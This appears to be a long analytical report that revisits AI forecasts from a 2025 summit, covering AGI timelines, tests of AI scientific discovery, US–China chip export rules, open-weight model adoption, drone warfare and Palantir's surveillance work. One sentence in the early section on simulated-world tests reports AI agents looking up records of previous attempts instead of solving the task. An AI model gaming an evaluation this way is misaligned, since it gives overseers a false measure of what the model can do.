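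Old text is also scarce. Talkie, one of the largest of these historical models, was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text published before 1930. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. Many important physics papers also first appeared in German, so English training text lacks the originals. When a historical model fails, the cause may be too little training text rather than a general inability of AI to make such leaps. Hassabis wanted to test "one of these modern AI systems", but there may not be enough text from before 1901 to train one.

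To get around these problems, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing AI on a range of past breakthroughs, including evolution and quantum mechanics. The AI could ask for experiments, and the testers would turn down any that were impossible at the time of the breakthrough.

Other tests use invented worlds, whose laws cannot appear in any book. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, it came up with a different, wrong law for each system. That model specialised in orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about the leading general models. ARIA (2026), Britain's agency for ambitious research, has tested whether more general AI agents can find the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of working out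 the rules.

Zahavy, one of Hassabis's researchers, doubts that language models can pass at all. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy argued that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction and could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He concluded that Einstein must have used abduction, which he thinks language models lack. Like Hassabis, he recommended world models.

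The argument about Einstein is persuasive, but it does not prove that a language model could never do what Einstein did. Hassabis and Schmidt both suspected that great scientists make their leaps by analogy, applying an idea from one field to another. If they are right, a model trained on writing from every field may be well placed to make such leaps. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, since Zahavy had already accepted that AI was rapidly mastering deduction.

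### Schmidt and Sacks on the "San Francisco narrative"

All four hosts took part in Schmidt's session. The one who raised AGI was almost certainly Sacks, because Speak AI's *Eric Schmidt on AI, the Battle with China* quotes Schmidt praising that host's "incredibly important work in the White House".

Sacks said that after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, talk of imminent AGI had created "almost like a panicky atmosphere in Washington". For example, policymakers had wanted to restrict open-source AI to keep it from China. He thought people had since pulled back from the idea of imminent AGI, and that this made policy calmer and more rational.

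Schmidt praised the administration's AI policy but told Sacks, "I don't agree with you on this AGI thing." He described what he called the San Francisco narrative, named after the city where its believers live. In this account, AI agents first change how businesses work. Recursive self-improvement follows, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds the next. Progress is fastest on what he called scale-free problems, such as programming and mathematics, where a system can keep practising as long as it has enough computing power. In about three years this produces superintelligence, in the form of a savant in chemistry, physics or mathematics. Schmidt accepted most of this but expected it to take six or seven years. RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt* describes an earlier keynote in which he gave much the same figures.

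For mathematics, even the three-year forecast now looks too slow. A system that helps settle dozens of the field's best-known problems in six months fairly matches Schmidt's "mathematician savant", and it arrived about a year after he spoke. Mathematics was the most likely field for this because a computer can check a proof. Chemists and physicists have to wait for experiments to test a new theory, so their fields may not advance as quickly.

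Sacks asked whether such a savant would count as general intelligence. Schmidt said no, because a general intelligence must be able to set its own objective function, the goal it tries to achieve. He and Sacks agreed there was no evidence that AI could do this. Schmidt said that people change their goals every day, but computers have trouble when the goal keeps changing, and nobody had an algorithm that let language models cope with it.

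Sacks then explained why he expected AI to work alongside people instead of replacing them. He said that a person can do a whole job from end to end, but an AI needs a prompt, and its first answer is never quite right, so someone has to check it, add context and ask again until the result is useful. AI therefore works "middle-to-middle", a phrase Sacks borrowed from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. He had made the same case a month earlier in a post on X, where he wrote that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*).

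Schmidt agreed that this was "exactly what's going to happen for the next few years". For him the real question was when AI would gain its own volition and look for new problems to solve. Sacks asked whether there was any evidence of recursive self-improvement. "Not yet," Schmidt said, though he had funded start-ups that claimed to be close.

A year later, AI was doing much more of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading that much research goes beyond doing the middle of the job, though Claude worked under human supervision. The exact figure deserves some caution because the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

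It is less clear that each gain is speeding up the next. If Anthropic's staff still do as much work as before, and that work is now 74% of the total, Claude's share makes the total about 35% larger. That is a substantial gain, but not the runaway growth of the San Francisco narrative, which would require Claude's share to keep rising and new models to arrive faster because of it. People also still set the company's goals, so this is not yet general intelligence by Schmidt's definition.

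Sacks's argument about policy depends on the forecast. Calm is useful if AGI is far away, but if it is near, officials who stop talking about it lose time to prepare. Sacks also had a stake in the answer, since the AI Action Plan he had helped to write loosened rules on the industry. The industry's pullback from near-term forecasts, which he welcomed, did not last long. Schmidt, the former Google chief, wrote in *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay dated 11 December, that many AI experts expected superintelligence within two to five years.

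### Musk's dates

Musk joined by video from Palo Alto. He guessed that AI might be "smarter than any single human at anything" in 2026 and would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2030, according to The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025).

The first forecast has not come true as worded, with less than a month of 2026 left. AI outdoes most or all people at some very hard things, including parts of mathematics, but "at anything" includes easy things, and the best models still make mistakes on questions that most people can answer. By early 2026 Musk had begun to allow more time, saying it would happen by the end of that year or "no later than next year", according to a report carried by LexisNexis. In the same report he gave 2030 or 2031 for AI smarter than all of humanity, although in January he had told an interviewer that he was "confident" of 2030,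 according to Fortune (2026). He has not said how to measure humanity's intelligence as a whole, so that forecast may be impossible to check.

Musk was more careful about robots. Tesla was finishing the design of the third version of Optimus, its humanoid robot, and he thought each would cost about $20,000 to $25,000 to make once the company was building a million a year. He did not say when it would reach that rate. In early 2026 he said Tesla would probably be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. Hassabis had told the summit that robotics was still at an early stage, with "a real wow moment" likely within a couple of years.

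### How Hassabis's forecast has moved

Hassabis has shortened his forecast since the summit. In April 2026 he called AGI within five years very likely and named computing power as the main bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. At Stanford in June, he predicted AGI in three to five years, give or take a year. He expected a change ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. By October his forecast to The Wall Street Journal was two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

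That puts AGI in late 2028 or 2029, before the earliest date Hassabis gave in Los Angeles. Kanchwala noted that news outlets disagree about some of his figures from early 2026, so it is uncertain how his forecast changed in between. Hassabis's forecasts should be discounted somewhat because his company benefits from excitement about AI. But he had the same interest in September 2025, when he told an audience of investors that his competitors were exaggerating, so his change of mind is informative even if the new date is wrong.

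One reason for it, according to 澎湃新闻, is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis also runs. At the summit he said he expected its drug programmes to enter the preclinical phase in 2026. They have done so, and the company planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. This is good evidence that AI can speed up science, but weaker evidence that AGI is close, because Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, and a system like AlphaFold can be superb at one task without being general. Hassabis described it on stage as a hybrid that learns from data but also has built-in rules of chemistry, such as the angles at which atoms bond.

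Hassabis's example also weakens the link Sacks drew between belief in imminent AGI and panicky policy. In the October interview, Hassabis opposed writing rules before people understood the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Yet he had warned in Dublin a week earlier, according to a report Kanchwala cited, of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards.

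## Competition with China, open models and drone warfare

Eric Schmidt warned the summit on 9 September that most of the world would end up using Chinese AI, because Chinese companies released open-weight models while American companies mostly kept theirs closed. He argued that US limits on chip sales, and capital markets too shallow to pay for giant data centers, kept Chinese companies from pursuing AGI, so they were putting AI into consumer apps and robots instead.

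Chinese companies were in fact pursuing AGI. DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model had startled Western investors in January 2025, had long said AGI was its goal. Two weeks after the summit, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said his company was aiming beyond it, at superintelligence.

Schmidt was right that Chinese companies had much less money. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, told the summit that each of the big American cloud companies was investing about $80 billion a year. When the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, each raised a little over half a billion dollars, less than one of those American companies would invest in three days at that rate.

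The chip shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to release their models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). It still planned to publish the model's weights within days, which would let companies with spare computing capacity run K3 for customers Moonshot could not serve.

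### The chip rules and Sacks's part in them

The limits Schmidt had in mind date mostly from the Biden administration, which barred sales of the best AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 but allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. At the time of the summit, American companies could sell China the H20 under licence, but not their best chips, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

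The H20 moves data in and out of memory almost as fast as Nvidia's more powerful H200, but does arithmetic at only about a seventh of the speed. Running a model to answer users' questions depends heavily on memory speed, while training depends more on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore decent for running models but poor for training them.

David Sacks had argued for looser rules on chip exports. He opposed a Biden rule that would have capped exports to most countries, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, and he defended the resumption of H20 sales to China. He reasoned that if Chinese companies could not buy American chips, they would buy from Huawei, and the money would help Huawei catch up. He thought it was better to sell them second-rate American chips and keep them dependent. But even second-rate chips help Chinese companies build and run AI, and Sacks told the summit that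 he didn't want China to dominate AI either.

The rules loosened further after the summit. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials would now consider each application instead of presuming they should refuse it. The revision capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

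In July the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Kessler was also pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter before it stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November. The company has left Chinese data centers out of its next sales forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

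Sacks's plan to keep China dependent has had limited success. He said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). But this doesn't show that Sacks was wrong to oppose stricter controls, which might have given Chinese chipmakers even more customers.

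Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a data center in a country such as Malaysia. Since 2023, the US government has required a licence to sell the chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government had to restate this requirement in May 2026, a year after it stopped enforcing parts of a different Biden rule. But a Chinese customer could still rent chips from an operator with no Chinese owner.

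On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an emergency rule to close this gap. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), exporters and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers, and sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require new licences. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal that included his relationship with a Chinese business associate. Johnson wrote that she reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and her company, Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

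### Why lower precision saves computing power

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have by training at lower precision. Schmidt mentioned 8-bit or even 4-bit training. A model's parameters are numbers, and developers have usually trained with 16 bits for each, which allows 65,536 different values. Eight bits allow 256 values, and four bits allow 16.

Shorter numbers take up less memory and move through the machine faster. A trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The circuits that multiply short numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia's H200 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

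The difficulty is rounding, because training makes a very large number of tiny corrections to the parameters. If a parameter can be 0.5 or 1.0 but nothing in between, a correction of 0.001 is rounded away and the model learns nothing from it. Engineers get around this by keeping a precise master copy of the parameters and doing most of the multiplication on rounded copies. They also give each small block of numbers its own scale, so that the few available values cover the range of numbers in that block.

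DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8 bits in 2024, so Schmidt was describing an established method. Training in 4 bits is harder, and the H20 and H200 have no circuits for 4-bit multiplication, so on those chips using 4 bits saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

### Who uses Chinese models

Open-weight models usually come without their training data, though Schmidt spoke as if the two went together. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) reserved "open source" for models whose makers also publish their data and code, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2, and classed DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), in the state newspaper People's Daily, made the same distinction, explaining that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights. Without the data,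 outsiders can run and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or check what its maker left out. Some licences also limit use, such as Kimi K3's, which requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by running the model for others.

His prediction about use has held up well among developers. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Qwen passed Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025, the month he spoke. Fortune (2025) reported that Airbnb's chief executive said in October that the company was using Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has since published three comparisons, all based on outside data. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, used figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source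 AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cited Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reported a South Korean think tank's study.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, 5 to 11 October 2026 | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion |
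| Hugging Face downloads over six months to August 2026 | Qwen: over 3 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |
| Base of new South Korean models, January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% |

The South Korean figures are the strongest evidence, because building on a model is a deliberate choice. In 2023, only 1.2% of the country's new releases were built on Chinese models. Downloads are weaker evidence, since automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly.

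The OpenRouter numbers cover a small and unusual part of the market. The platform handled 172 trillion tokens that week, while People's Daily put China's use at more than 500 trillion tokens a day, about twenty times OpenRouter's daily average. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The national totals seem to count only models near the top of the ranking, because the five leading Chinese models account for 81.8 trillion of the 86.7 trillion tokens attributed to Chinese models. Three of those five are cheap "Flash" versions, so America's share of spending is probably larger than its share of tokens.

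*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at research papers that relied on a single family of models and found that 60.5% of the open-weight choices were Chinese. Qwen alone appeared in 22% of these papers and made up about half of the open-weight choices, so around 44% of the papers used open-weight models and roughly 27% used Chinese ones. Chinese models lead among open models, but most of these researchers chose closed ones.

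The further an open model trails the best closed one, the more users give up by choosing it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

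These gaps grow by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October, and 64 days behind when the company published its weights on 4 November. The gap has not narrowed steadily over the longer run. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

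A delay of a few months matters a lot to someone trying to find software flaws first, but much less to a company that sorts invoices. Price also matters, and according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its launch and scored only slightly lower on one independent index. Schmidt's forecast is therefore plausible for businesses and governments that build their own systems, but much less certain for the far larger number of people who just use a chat app.

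### Joe Tsai's objection to the idea of a race

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, had a business reason to play down the rivalry, but he also challenged an assumption that Schmidt and Sacks shared. One of the hosts had asked Sacks, "not in any official capacity", whether America and China could succeed together. His answer was still hard to separate from his role as the president's AI adviser. According to the transcript of All-In's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI's Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*, Sacks replied that power, unlike economics, is to some degree a zero-sum game. He said he bore no ill will towards Chinese people who wanted their country to be the strongest, but he wanted that for the United States, and in his "little part of the world" that meant winning the AI race.

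Tsai answered that in AI "there's no such thing as winning the race". A new model takes the lead every week, he said, and he doubted that AI models have the network effects that let one online marketplace crowd out the rest. He thought the winner would be whoever adopted AI fastest, not whoever had the strongest model. Alibaba had released models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for phones and laptops. He cited an unnamed survey in which the share of Chinese firms using AI rose from 8% to nearly half in a year. The government wanted AI agents and devices to reach 90% penetration by 2030.

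Alibaba benefits from faster adoption because it gives Qwen away and rents out the computers to run it. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), Tsai argued that companies with their own cloud services are better placed to profit from open models than companies that only make models. His argument also depends on AI improving gradually. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could become very large, and having the strongest model would matter much more.

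Tsai put AGI about twenty years away, far later than his chief executive's talk of certainty might suggest. When Sacks asked whether anyone in China feared out-of-control superintelligence, Tsai said officials didn't discuss it much because they believed they could control it better than America could.

### Drones and deterrence

Schmidt has a stake in drone warfare through his company Swift Beat, which agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with drones. He told the summit that a drone costing about $5,000 could destroy a $30 million tank.

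His price for the tank is high. The US Army pays roughly $10 million for a new Abrams, and export prices reach $30 million mainly because they include spare parts, ammunition and training. In a February 2025 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. But even if 70% fail and a tank takes five hits to destroy, an army needs about 17 drones, which cost $85,000 in total, less than 1% of the price of a $10 million Abrams. Watling and Reynolds found that drones were causing 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment, though they worked best alongside artillery.

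Schmidt then argued that AI could make such wars less likely. Each side would have AI plan its battles, so neither could predict the other's plan or be confident enough of winning to risk an attack. One host objected that whoever had drones left at the end would win.

A simple 1916 model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester helps show when the host is right. Suppose every drone can find and attack an enemy drone. A larger force then does more damage and spreads the enemy's attacks over more targets, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 10,000 drones fight 8,000 equally good ones to the end, the larger side has √(10,000² − 8,000²) = 6,000 left. To match the larger side, the smaller side would need drones 1.56 times as effective.

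Schmidt's uncertainty is real when the forces are similar in size, because a better battle plan might offset a small disadvantage in numbers, and neither side could be sure of that beforehand. A side outnumbered three to one would need drones nine times as effective. In that case factories would probably decide the outcome, and governments can estimate a rival's production. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

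Uncertainty can also cause wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which of them is stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why talking might not settle that disagreement. War is destructive, so there is normally a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, but each has reasons to hide its real strength and to bluff. A secret AI battle plan would make this worse, because a country could not prove how good its plan was without helping the enemy defeat it.

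Schmidt's argument works only if leaders respond to uncertainty with caution. Russia's leaders attacked Ukraine in 2022 expecting to take Kyiv within days. The speed of autonomous systems is another danger. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a war game in which that speed led to escalation the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence, but its result goes against Schmidt's prediction.

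### Karp on stability and surveillance

Alex Karp, head of Palantir, also spoke on 9 September. He said, when discussing China, that America's task was its own stability. This shifts attention from Chinese technology to whether Americans trust their own institutions, and Palantir's government work has become part of the dispute over that trust.

Karp rejected the charge that Palantir surveils citizens. The company says it does not collect or sell personal data. Its customers own the data and decide who may see it, and its software records what users look at so auditors can find abuse.

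Critics cite how Palantir's customers use its software. In April 2025 the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a system that helps the agency choose people to deport and track those who leave. The following month The New York Times reported that the administration had spread Palantir's software to more agencies, which could make it easier to merge their records on Americans. Palantir denied that it was building a master database. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a Palantir tool that shows ICE officers possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely an address is to be current. Some addresses came from the health department, which runs Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

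The tool targets immigrants, so it does not prove that Palantir helps the government spy on citizens in general. But people gave Medicaid their addresses to get health care, and the same method would work on citizens' records. In a similar case in 2023, Germany's constitutional court ruled that laws in two states gave police too much freedom to combine and analyse personal data. Police in one of the states, Hesse, were using Palantir's software, but the court objected only to the laws.

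Palantir's records can help an agency catch an employee who looks up a former partner. They offer much less protection when the agency itself decides to use the data in a way critics consider abusive.
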